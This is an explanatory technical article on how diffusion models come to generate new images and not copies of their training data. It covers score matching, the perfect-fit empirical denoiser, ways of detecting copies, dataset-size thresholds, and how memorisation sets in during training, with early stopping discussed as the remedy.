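# Why diffusion models and other generative networks generalise: simplicity bias and training past the point of memorisation

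## How diffusion models are trained, and why a perfect fit copies the training data

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, removes the noise at each step. Developers train the network on a finite collection of examples. They add noise to an example, have the network estimate the original, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The image generator Stable Diffusion works this way, as do leading systems for audio, video and protein design.

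We can write down the function with the lowest training error, and a generator that uses it returns only training examples. In *Diffusion and Flow Matching*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bertrand and Massias (2026) conclude that a properly trained diffusion model should only generate training data, and then ask why real ones generate anything new.

Real diffusion models usually fall short of a perfect fit. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained EDM, a leading image model, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any stage of training. Copying does happen in practice, though, and they cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered a few training images from Stable Diffusion. So something usually keeps trained networks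 from reaching the perfect fit, yet leaves them producing good images.

### From data to noise and back

In the simplest version of the method, noising an example x₀ means adding Gaussian noise to each of its d numbers. (For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, d is 3,072.)

x = x₀ + σε

Here ε is a vector of independent draws from the standard bell curve and σ is the noise level. Many papers instead use diffusion time t, which starts at 0 for clean data and increases with σ until the data is almost pure noise. Some versions also shrink x₀ as the noise grows, which rescales the formulas but doesn't change the argument.

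Noise turns the distribution of the data into a blurred one, with density p(x; σ). The score is the gradient of the logarithm of this density, ∇ log p(x; σ). At each point x it is an arrow towards more probable territory. The denoiser D(x, σ) is the best estimate of the clean example given the noisy one: the average of all the clean examples that could have led to x, each weighted by its probability. A classical identity, Tweedie's formula, ties the two together:

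D(x, σ) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x; σ)

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, interpret the formula as a single step towards higher probability density. Adding σ² times the score to the noisy point gives the denoised estimate, so a network that has learned either the score or the denoiser has also learned the other.

To generate something, the sampler draws a point from very broad Gaussian noise and then lowers σ gradually, moving the point as it goes. One rule for the movement, the probability-flow equation, involves no further randomness:

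dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ) = (x − D(x, σ)) / σ

Each time the noise level falls by one per cent, the point moves one per cent of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate. A second rule doubles the weight on the score and adds fresh noise at every step. Lai and colleagues show that, under both rules, the points follow the same sequence of blurred distributions as in the noising process, in reverse order. With the exact score of the true data, either rule produces a fair sample from that data.

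Nobody knows that score, because nobody knows the density of natural photographs. Denoising score matching is the training objective that makes the problem tractable. Take one training example xᵢ and one draw of noise. The noisy point xᵢ + σε lies under a bell curve centred on xᵢ, and the score of that one bell curve at that point is simply −ε/σ. The loss compares the network's output s with this known target:

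L = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖s(xᵢ + σε, σ) + ε/σ‖²

The sum runs over the n training examples, and E averages over noise draws and noise levels, usually with some weighting. The network is trained to predict the added noise, up to a factor of −1/σ.

Regression on single noisy examples can recover the score of a whole distribution because many pairs of example and noise lead to the same x. The output with the smallest average squared error at x is the average of those pairs' targets, which is the score of the blurred distribution. Lai and colleagues state this as a theorem: the loss equals the squared distance to the exact score plus a constant that does not depend on the network.

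### The best fit to a finite training set

The theorem holds for whatever distribution the examples come from, and during training they come from a list. The score that minimises the loss is therefore the score of the blurred list. Blurring n points produces n bell curves of equal weight, one on each training example, so the density is a mixture of Gaussians:

p̂(x; σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²I)

Its score takes one line of calculus. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the sum of the gradients divided by the sum. Each bell curve has the gradient (xᵢ − x)/σ² times its own height, which gives

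∇ log p̂(x; σ) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (xᵢ − x)

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the empirical score. The weight wᵢ(x) is the share of the density at x that comes from the bell curve around example i, and the weights add up to one. The model is meant to approximate the population score, ∇ log p(x; σ), which is the score of the true data after noising. Putting the empirical score into Tweedie's formula gives the perfect-fit denoiser, Σᵢ wᵢ(x) xᵢ, a weighted average of training examples. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls it the "empirical optimal denoiser", and other work calls it the "empirical Bayes denoiser".

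*Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) works out how the average behaves at both extremes of σ. When σ is very large, all the weights are equal and the denoiser returns the mean of the training set, whatever the input. When σ is very small, the nearest training example has all the weight and the denoiser returns that example. The change between these extremes is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on 1/σ², so halving σ raises the ratio between any two weights to its fourth power.

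Once one training example xₖ has practically all the weight in the empirical score, the probability-flow equation becomes dx/dσ = (x − xₖ)/σ. Its solution is x − xₖ = Cσ for some constant C, so the distance to the training example shrinks to zero in proportion to the noise. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a path of this deterministic sampler can end only at a training example or on a boundary where two or more examples are equally near. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives a shorter argument. The empirical score exactly reverses the process of adding noise to the training set, so following it to zero noise leads back to the training set.

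Bertrand and Massias derive the same kind of closed-form solution for flow matching, a closely related method that learns a velocity field from noise to data. This solution also generates only training points.

A diffusion model therefore produces new samples only if it misses the optimum of its training objective. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) states that any creativity seen in experiments comes from a failure to optimise the objective perfectly. That is correct, but failure alone explains very little, since most ways of getting the score wrong produce bad images. Some produce blurry copies of the training data. Baptista and colleagues point to a published example of a score with small estimation error whose samples are just training examples with Gaussian blur. An explanation of generalisation must also show why the networks tend to make errors that produce good new images.

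In ordinary regression, a large enough network can bring its training error to zero. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that denoising score matching always leaves some error, because the noise is continuous and two training examples can lead to the same noisy point. It hardly matters in high dimensions, where two different photographs with moderate noise on them almost never look the same. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, show that at a fixed noise level, with n and d growing in proportion, this remaining error is exponentially small in d.

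### Two training points on a line

The smallest interesting case, which Chen also analyses, has one dimension and two training examples, −1 and +1. The two weights are proportional to exp(x/σ²) for the point +1 and exp(−x/σ²) for the point −1, after a common factor cancels. The perfect-fit denoiser is their difference divided by their sum:

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

Suppose the true data are uniform on the interval from −1 to +1, and the two training examples happened to fall at the ends. The right denoiser for uniform data averages all values in the interval, weighting them by a bell curve of width σ centred on x. The two functions compare as follows.

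| Noise level σ | Noisy value x | Perfect-fit denoiser | Right answer for uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

At high noise the two denoisers give similar answers, both close to the mean of the data. At σ = 0.3 they give very different answers for x = 0.2. The right denoiser leaves the point where it is, because the uniform distribution is equally dense on either side. The perfect-fit denoiser returns 0.98, because the only training points are −1 and +1, and +1 is a little nearer. A sampler that follows the perfect-fit denoiser from x = 0.2 reaches about 0.6 when the noise has halved to 0.15, and ends at 1. Only a path that stays exactly at zero avoids both training points. A sampler that follows the right denoiser from x = 0.2 stays within about 0.001 of where it started.

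The last row of the table shows why training favours the wrong function. When the noisy value is 1.0 and the original example was +1, the correct denoiser for uniform data outputs 0.76, an error of 0.24, while the copying function, tanh(x/σ²), has almost no error. The copying function also has the lower loss averaged over noisy versions of −1 and +1, and more training on these two examples cannot change that. The examples are also consistent with a coin that lands on −1 or +1, in which case tanh(x/σ²) would be the population denoiser and copying would be correct. If a network fills in the interval between the examples, the cause is something other than the loss, such as its architecture or the way training proceeds. Chen shows that a smoothed version of the empirical score, with a gentler slope between the two points, does fill it in.

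### Copying, novelty and fidelity

Memorisation means generating near-exact copies of training examples. Gu and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They take this rule from Yoon and colleagues, who found that it agrees with human judgement. The rule is meant for large collections of images and is unreliable elsewhere. If the training data are only −1 and +1, for example, it counts every sample within 0.5 of either value as a copy, which includes half the output of a perfect generator of uniform data between −1 and 1. Marion and Wu instead compare images using a network built to detect copies, and flag a generated image if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6. Memorisation percentages from papers that use different tests are not directly comparable.

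Marion and Wu also supply the vocabulary for the opposite of copying. Novelty is the absence of copies. Fidelity is a match between the generated samples and the true data distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity, and a model that outputs its training set has high fidelity and no novelty. Generalisation is the two together. (Bertrand and Massias list diversity as a separate requirement. Matching the whole distribution already includes matching its variety.)

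The Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual measure of image fidelity, compares summary statistics of generated and real pictures. Gu and colleagues observe that it is close to its best value when a model copies a large part of its training data, so a good score is not evidence that the model's images are new.

A diffusion model can overfit its training objective without copying its training images. Kaiser and Kollmann measured how well EDM and its successor EDM2 remove noise from training images and from images held back from training. The models did better on training images, especially at intermediate noise levels, and the gap widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. With enough training, the error on held-back images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling, which is the standard sign of overfitting. The generated images can still be new at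 this point. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show in theory, for an idealised kind of very wide network, that the training loss can fall almost to zero long before the sampler reproduces only training examples.

### What "past the point of memorisation" can mean

Claims that diffusion models generalise past the point of memorisation run together three situations, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

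The mildest reading is that the network generalises even though it is overparameterised, with enough parameters to fit the training set completely. This is well supported. In a representative run by Marion and Wu, a network with 92 million parameters was trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, giving it about fifteen parameters for every number in the training data. It produced novel images first and copies later, so it had the capacity to copy from the start. The idealised networks of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues can represent the empirical score exactly, but they too go through a long stretch of training without doing so.

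It is less clear whether EDM can memorise all 50,000 images. Gu and colleagues at first suspected that it lacked the capacity. But when they gave the model a random label for each image as an extra input, more than 65 per cent of the images it generated were copies. This suggests that EDM has spare capacity when trained without the labels, but does not prove it, because labels also make the task easier by requiring the model to recall only the few images that share a label.

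A stronger reading is that the network has gone over the same examples many times and still does not copy them. EDM, for example, showed no copying on CIFAR-10 through about 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The noise is fresh each time, so the network never gets exactly the same input twice, but the underlying 50,000 images are the same. Most claims about early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, concern this situation. Marion and Wu argue that early stopping largely explains why large models do not copy, because the training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to n, and developers of these models stop well before then.

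The evidence is against the strongest reading of "training past the point of memorisation", which is that a model still generalises after it has begun to copy, or comes to generalise again. When Gu and colleagues extended training to 40,000 epochs on 1,000 images, over 90 per cent of the output consisted of copies. Marion and Wu continued their CIFAR-10 runs after copying began, and the proportion of copies only rose. Theory gives no reason to expect a recovery either, since the empirical score minimises the loss, and in the model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues training eventually reaches it. The claim that diffusion models "generalise despite being able to memorise" is well supported, but these experiments give no support to the claim that they generalise after memorising.

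### Simplicity bias

One proposed reason why networks reach a useful denoiser before they fit the training data perfectly is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions sooner than complex ones, or in preference to them. Definitions of "simple" vary. For Chen, a simple function is a smooth one, with little total curvature. Under spectral bias, a form of simplicity bias, the network learns the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cites findings that large diffusion models are biased at first towards a Gaussian approximation of the data, where simplicity means using only the mean and the covariance. The two-point example shows why such a bias could matter. At σ = 0.3 the perfect-fit denoiser has a slope of about 11 at zero, and the slope grows without limit as the noise falls, while the right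 denoiser for uniform data has a slope of about 1. A network that is slow to learn steep functions would come near the right denoiser before it could fit the training data perfectly. In ordinary prediction tasks, a network can often fit its training data completely and still do well on new data, so a preference for simple functions can help even at a perfect fit. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the lack of such benign overfitting in diffusion models as well documented, so in these models the bias has to act before the fit is complete.

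## How dataset size decides between copying and new images

A network that copies its training set when trained on a hundred photographs will produce new pictures when trained on a hundred thousand. Several groups have found this since 2022, using different networks and kinds of picture. They mostly compared models at the end of training, either after a fixed number of passes through the data or once the output had stopped visibly changing. The dataset size at which copying stops therefore applies only to a particular network and length of training. It also depends on what the researchers count as a copy.

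### Recognising a copy

Generated copies rarely match their originals pixel for pixel, so counting them requires a limit on how different a copy can be. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) first used the root-mean-square difference between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. This failed on CIFAR-10. Even with a strict limit of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies and green landscapes, which are close to many training images. One new picture with a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, while a real copy was 0.07 from its original. However, the sky picture was about as close to many other training images, whereas almost all the others were more than 0.2 away from the copy.

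A relative distance solves this problem. Nasr and colleagues divided the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by half the average distance to its fifty nearest. Gu and colleagues adopted a simpler rule from Yoon and colleagues, which counts a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as its second nearest.

The simpler rule can miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-perfect copy of it is equally far from both, so the ratio is one and the rule doesn't count the copy. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and models copy duplicated images most readily. Averaging over fifty neighbours largely avoids the problem. But any measure based on pixel distance can miss a copy that is shifted or cropped, or a picture that reuses only part of a training image.

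Copy-detection features are meant for those cases. A network such as SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) turns each image into a list of numbers and is trained to give an image and its altered versions similar lists. Two images count as matching if the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, exceeds a threshold. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks on ten image collections, and SSCD did best on the five that the researchers had built by placing pieces of one image inside another.

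Comparing features with a single similarity score for the whole image handles collages badly. If a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it should match both, but then the two photographs must also score as fairly similar to each other, although they share nothing. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this by splitting the feature list into chunks and keeping the best-matching chunk. The choice of threshold is also a judgement, and they used 0.5 where Marion and Wu used 0.6. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, Somepalli and colleagues found no image scoring above 0.65. The highest scores came from classes whose pictures all look alike, such as theatre curtains and bananas, and on inspection none was an exact copy. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, object to the whole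 approach because, they argue, it replaces the question of what a copy is with the equally hard question of how a second neural network's features relate to its input.

### Copies from deployed models

Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that large public models do copy some of their training images. They tested Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. For each caption of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, they generated 500 pictures from different noise. If ten or more of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training data. From 175 million generated pictures, they recovered 94 training images to within a pixel distance of 0.15. They raised the total to 109 by inspecting pictures by eye.

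Google's Imagen, a larger model that trained for longer on fewer images, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images tested. It also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which occurred only once. The same test on Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual training images found no copies.

Somepalli and colleagues found an apparently far higher rate of copying. They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 randomly chosen captions, and about 170 of the resulting images, or 1.88 per cent, had a similarity score above 0.5 with some training image. Their definition of copying is broader, since it includes a reused sofa or background in an otherwise new picture. They searched only 12 million training images, less than 0.6 per cent of the data, so the true figure under their definition is probably higher.

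Both groups found that duplication makes copying more likely. The images that Nasr and colleagues extracted mostly had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training set, although their search favoured such images. In the collection that Somepalli and colleagues searched, a random image occurred about 12 times and a closely copied one about 34 times. Duplication has this effect only when it is uneven. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every image a thousand times would leave the model unchanged, given the same number of training updates. But an image that occurs a hundred times among millions of single ones has a hundred times the usual weight in the empirical score, and the network trains on it a hundred times in each pass, so a large dataset does little to prevent that image from being copied.

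### Shrinking the training set

Smaller models allow cleaner experiments because researchers can choose the training set. Somepalli and colleagues trained diffusion models on 300 and on 3,000 celebrity portraits and compared them with a public model trained on the full set of 30,000. Almost every image from the 300-portrait model closely matched a training image. The 3,000-portrait model produced obvious copies, but rarely. Images from the public model were about as similar to the training images as the training images were to one another. Yoon and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2023 workshop paper, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*.

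Gu and colleagues ran the most systematic series of experiments. EDM copied noticeably when trained for the usual length of time on 2,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but hardly at all with 10,000 or 20,000. They then trained ten times longer and looked for the largest training set at which at least 90 per cent of the outputs were still copies. Lowering the image resolution sharply increased the size of that set. The last column of the table gives the number of images multiplied by the number of values in each.

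| Picture size | Largest training set with 90 per cent copies | Values in that training set |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | about 1,000 | 3.1 million |
| 16 × 16 | just over 4,000 | just over 3.1 million |
| 8 × 8 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |

The network could copy roughly the same amount of raw data at the two larger picture sizes. The smallest pictures don't fit this pattern, so it is at best a rule of thumb. The variety of the pictures mattered much less, since drawing them from ten classes instead of one lowered the limit only slightly.

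If a sample contains no copies, copies are probably rare, but how rare depends on the sample's size. Gu and colleagues found none among 10,000 pictures from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of the same collection, and generated about a million pictures. They recovered 1,280 different training images, or roughly one for every 800 pictures. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about a dozen. The results don't conflict, because the two studies used training sets of different sizes and different rules for what counts as a copy, but the copying that Nasr and colleagues found would have been easy to miss in a small sample.

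### Two networks with no training images in common

A low copy count shows only that the generated images are new. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) devised a more demanding test in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of face photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels, and divided it into two sets with no image in common. They trained one network on each set, started both from the same noise, and compared the results. Two networks that have each learned only their own examples will produce different faces, so if they produce the same face, they must have learned something that both sets have in common.

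With up to 100 images per set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the images in either set. These two networks removed noise equally well from training images and from images held back from training, at every noise level.

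The two networks did not always agree. From one starting point, they stayed close for about half of the generation process and then diverged towards different faces. But the main result held for photographs of bedrooms, and for a second architecture with only 700,000 parameters, which needed just 20,000 bedroom pictures at 32 × 32 pixels. Larger pictures need larger training sets, though the number of pictures needed grows more slowly than the number of pixels. Researchers can also repeat the comparison during training to see when the networks start to agree.

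The test measures one of two components of a denoiser's error. Let D₁ and D₂ be the denoisers learned from two independent training sets of the same size, D̄ the average over all such training sets, and D* the right denoiser for the true data. Then, averaging over training sets,

E‖D₁ − D₂‖² = 2 E‖D₁ − D̄‖²

E‖D₁ − D*‖² = E‖D₁ − D̄‖² + ‖D̄ − D*‖²

The first term on the right of the second line is the variance, the error that comes from which images happened to be in the training set. The last term is the bias, the error that remains whichever images are drawn. The disagreement between the two networks is twice the variance and does not involve D*. Close agreement therefore rules out copying and other overfitting, but the bias can still be large.

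Two networks trained on different data can agree closely and still generate poor images. Suppose a network could compute only linear functions of the noisy image. With enough data, two copies trained on different sets would learn almost exactly the same denoiser, the best linear one. Both would then generate samples from a Gaussian distribution, which look nothing like sharp photographs.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, which is a weaker condition than novelty and fidelity together. They treat the quality of the generated faces as suggestive evidence that the bias is small. They also prove that the denoiser's excess error over D*, suitably weighted and summed across noise levels, bounds the gap between the generated and true distributions from above. This bound can't be computed for photographs because D* is unknown.

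The network had 7.6 million parameters, while 100,000 images of this size contain at least 640 million values, more than eighty for each parameter. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can learn from faces without depending on the particular faces it was trained on, but it is not evidence that an overparameterised network does so.

### Different networks, the same images

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on the same data, CIFAR-10. The models included several convolutional networks and a transformer, and differed in how they added noise and how their developers had trained them. The researchers started all seven from the same 10,000 samples of random noise, used samplers that add no further randomness, and counted how often two models produced images with an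 SSCD similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair did so for 70 per cent of the starting points. They found no such agreement among generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator.

Agreement between models is not in itself evidence of generalisation, because models trained on the same data can agree by copying it. Zhang and colleagues found such copying when they trained models on small sets. The models agreed with one another and with the output of the empirical score, which the researchers computed from its formula. On larger sets the agreement between models weakened, and on still larger ones it returned, but the models now produced new images.

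They conclude that the models in the second group have learned the score of the true data. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Agreement between networks built in different ways makes an error peculiar to one architecture less likely, but the networks can still share errors, including any that come from their common training set. Two further experiments had a known target. In the first, which used data from a mixture of two Gaussians in 48 dimensions, the error in the learned score fell as the training set grew. In the second, Zhang and colleagues trained a new model on 50,000 pictures generated by an existing one, and the two models agreed on 80 per cent of starting points. The second target is an easy one, because a network of the same architecture produced it and so can represent it.

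Models that produce the same image from pure noise can still differ on other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used these models to fill in missing parts of a picture, the convolutional networks still agreed with one another, but much less with the transformers. The researchers suggest this may be because the task gives the networks inputs unlike those used in training.

### Capacity as the explanation

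The obvious explanation for all these results is that a network copies its training set if it has the capacity to store it, and otherwise has to find a more compact representation. Buchanan and colleagues turned this idea into a testable prediction. They used artificial data in d dimensions from K well-separated Gaussian clusters, each with the same variance s² in every direction. Their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians with adjustable centres and a shared, adjustable variance. M is the model's capacity. With K components, the model can represent the correct denoiser, and with one component for each of the n training examples, it can represent the empirical score.

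Their hypothesis is that a trained model of intermediate size does whichever of two things gives the lower training loss. It can use the right denoiser, or it can store M of the training examples and behave as if the others did not exist. They calculated how far the loss of each lies above that of the perfect-fit denoiser. In high dimensions, and in the notation used here for the noise, the results are approximately

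right denoiser: d s²σ² / (s² + σ²)

partial copier: C d s² (1 − M/n), with C between 1 and 2

The right denoiser has some error on every example, because it can identify the cluster but not which member of it was in the training set. The partial copier has almost no error on the examples it has stored, but for each of the others it returns the wrong members of the right cluster. If it returns a single stored example, the squared error is about 2ds², the typical squared distance between two members of a cluster, which corresponds to C = 2.

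Averaging over noise levels and setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover:

M = n (1 − w/C)

Here w is a weighted average of σ²/(s² + σ²). The dimension d cancels and K does not appear, so the capacity at which copying takes over should be a fixed fraction of the number of training examples.

To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained such models for many combinations of n, d and K. For each combination, they recorded the smallest M at which at least half of the generated samples were copies under the one-third rule. The switch came at M = (4/5)n, a formula that was accurate to within one or two components on average, including in settings they had not used to fit it. With 200 training examples, the switch comes at about 160 components. Models with M well below the switch had nearly the same loss on new data as the right denoiser, so they had fidelity as well as novelty. The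 researchers saw a similar switch with artificial pictures made by colouring in the outlines of clothes.

Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights on the noise levels to match the observed switches. With s fixed, this amounts to fitting a single number, the fraction 4/5, rather than deriving it from the theory. The theory does predict that the same fraction works for every n, d and K, and that prediction succeeded. This success is weaker evidence than the small errors suggest, because any account in which copying requires storage proportional to n would also give a straight line.

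### What capacity leaves unexplained

The calculation covers models with fewer components (M) than training examples (n). Once M reaches n, the model can represent the empirical score, which always has the lowest loss, so the same hypothesis predicts that every overparameterised network will copy its training data. Yet Marion and Wu's 92-million-parameter network went from generating new images to copying while its capacity stayed the same.

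Their wider experiments used networks of 3 to 201 million parameters and training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. More data delayed copying and improved the best images produced before it began. Larger networks copied sooner, as the capacity explanation suggests, but their best images were also better. The ratio of capacity to data therefore doesn't determine image quality by itself, because raising it by adding parameters improves the best images, while raising it by removing data makes them worse.

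The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much a network will copy. When Gu and colleagues widened EDM to about 219 million parameters, the largest training set it would almost entirely copy grew from 1,000 images to about 5,000. When they made it deeper instead, with about 138 million parameters, the limit was between 1,000 and 2,000, below its peak at a moderate depth. Changing only how the network receives the noise level reduced copying considerably. The random labels that turned most of EDM's output into copies also had little to do with its size.

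The larger gap is in explaining which images a network produces when it cannot copy. Buchanan and colleagues used a model that could represent the right denoiser exactly with a few components, so it had a good alternative to copying by design. A network too small to store 100,000 faces could store only some of them, or return blurred averages. Without some built-in preference, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues note, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so 100,000 faces would be far too few. When they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random way, the network removed noise much less well, although the number of images and the lowest achievable error were unchanged.

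## What happens as training continues

Most of the experiments on dataset size evaluated a network only once, at the end of training. In 2025 two research groups independently generated images at many points during training. Both found that an overparameterised network first learns to generate new images, continues to do so for a while, and then begins to copy its training set. Copying starts later when the training set is larger.

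### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity portraits, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. Their standard network had 4 million parameters. At 40 points in each run they generated 10,000 faces, counted copies with the one-third rule, and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

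To compute the FID, researchers pass each picture through Inception, an image classifier, which turns it into a list of features. They then compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features across the generated pictures with those across real ones:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the means and covariances match exactly. Values for different picture collections are not comparable.

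In the portrait runs, the FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps (parameter updates), whatever the size of the training set. This is the generalisation time, τ_gen. Copies appeared later, at the memorisation time, τ_mem, which depended on the size of the set. When Bonnaire and colleagues plotted the share of copies against the number of steps per training image, τ/n, the curves for different training sets rose together at about 300.

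τ_gen ≈ 100,000 steps

τ_mem ≈ 300 n steps

For 1,024 portraits, the second formula gives about 307,000 steps. At 190,000 steps, the network trained on that set had an FID of 35.1 and produced no copies. At 1.62 million steps, 47.2 per cent of its output was copies.

The two times are equal when n is about 330. A network trained on fewer portraits than that starts copying before it generates its best images, so there is no good time to stop training. With 10,000 portraits, the network generates good new images from 100,000 steps to 3 million, according to the formulas.

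At the one low noise level the researchers measured, the training error and the error on held-back faces at first fell together, as expected if the denoiser doesn't yet depend on which faces are in the training set. Then the error on held-back faces began to rise. This also happened at a time proportional to n, and always before the first copies appeared. A network has to overfit for a while before its samples reproduce training images.

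Wider networks generated good images after fewer training steps, but they also began copying training images sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters and found that doubling the width halved both τ_gen and τ_mem. The training-set size at which the two times are equal was therefore about the same for all three. The researchers caution that three widths are too few to establish a general rule.

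The standard network is overparameterised only for the smaller training sets. It has about four parameters for every pixel value in 1,024 portraits, but only one for every eight values in 32,768. In the run on the largest set, the error on held-back faces stayed close to the training error through 11 million steps. According to the formula, copying should have started at 9.8 million steps, and overfitting should have shown before that. Bonnaire and colleagues expect overfitting to disappear once a training set is too large for the network to represent the set's empirical score. But this run is weak evidence for such a limit, because it ended so soon after the predicted time.

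FID is an imperfect measure of fidelity, so a second experiment used data whose true distribution was known. The researchers trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on examples drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions. They then estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the network's, which is zero only when the two are identical. The divergence fell almost to zero before the network produced any copies, so in this simple case the network did learn the distribution first. The divergence later rose again, starting at a time proportional to n.

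### Larger networks, and text

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained much larger networks, with about half a billion parameters each, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures. Even with the largest set, the network had about ten parameters for every value in the data. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. The number of steps before overfitting began was again close to proportional to n.

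At the onset, the network trained on 16,384 pictures had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. Favero and colleagues measured the FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. A model that copies can also have a low FID, so the evidence that the network's pictures were new is the copy count. The FID rose as training went on, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety.

Favero and colleagues also repeated a test devised by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, in which two networks train on sets with no image in common and then generate images from the same noise. They used 2,048 faces in each set. The two networks produced nearly identical images until copying began. After that, their images grew steadily less alike and closer to each network's own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found agreement with 100,000 faces and copying with 100, in both cases at the end of training. Favero and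 colleagues saw both in the same pair of networks at different times. The dataset size at which copying seems to stop therefore depends partly on how long the networks are trained.

The two networks sometimes agreed on flawed faces, which Favero and colleagues describe as coherent in their details but not as a whole. They call this partial generalisation and study it further with an artificial grammar. In terms of the two-network test, the variance was small but some bias remained. A training set of 2,048 faces was too small for these networks to learn everything about a face before they began copying.

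The same sequence occurs in text. MD4, a masked diffusion model, learns to fill in hidden characters instead of removing Gaussian noise. Favero and colleagues trained a version with 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. Its predictions of held-back text improved at first, then got worse as the model began to reproduce training passages with only a few wrong letters. The training time at which copying began was again proportional to n. This is better evidence about when copying starts than about the quality of the text generated before then, because the researchers tested how well the model predicted text, not how well it wrote, and the largest training set was only as long as a short novel.

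They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned pictures. After 8,192 steps, its images were about as varied as the pictures in the collection. By the end, at 262,144 steps, the generated images' average similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled. The model could already generate images before fine-tuning, so the experiment concerns only the start of copying.

### Early stopping in practice

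These results suggest a simple way to avoid copying. The developer holds some examples out of training, tracks the loss on both the training and held-out examples, and stops training when the two losses separate. Overfitting comes before copying, so stopping at this point leaves some margin before copying begins.

A developer can also estimate the stopping time in advance. Favero and colleagues fitted the relation between n and τ_mem on CIFAR-10 sets of at most 2,048 pictures, then predicted τ_mem for 16,384 pictures to within 12 per cent of the measured time. The developer has to measure the constant in the relation again for each kind of network and training method. In the Gaussian-mixture experiment, Bonnaire and colleagues changed the training method from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Both τ_gen and τ_mem came after far fewer steps,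 though τ_mem was still proportional to n.

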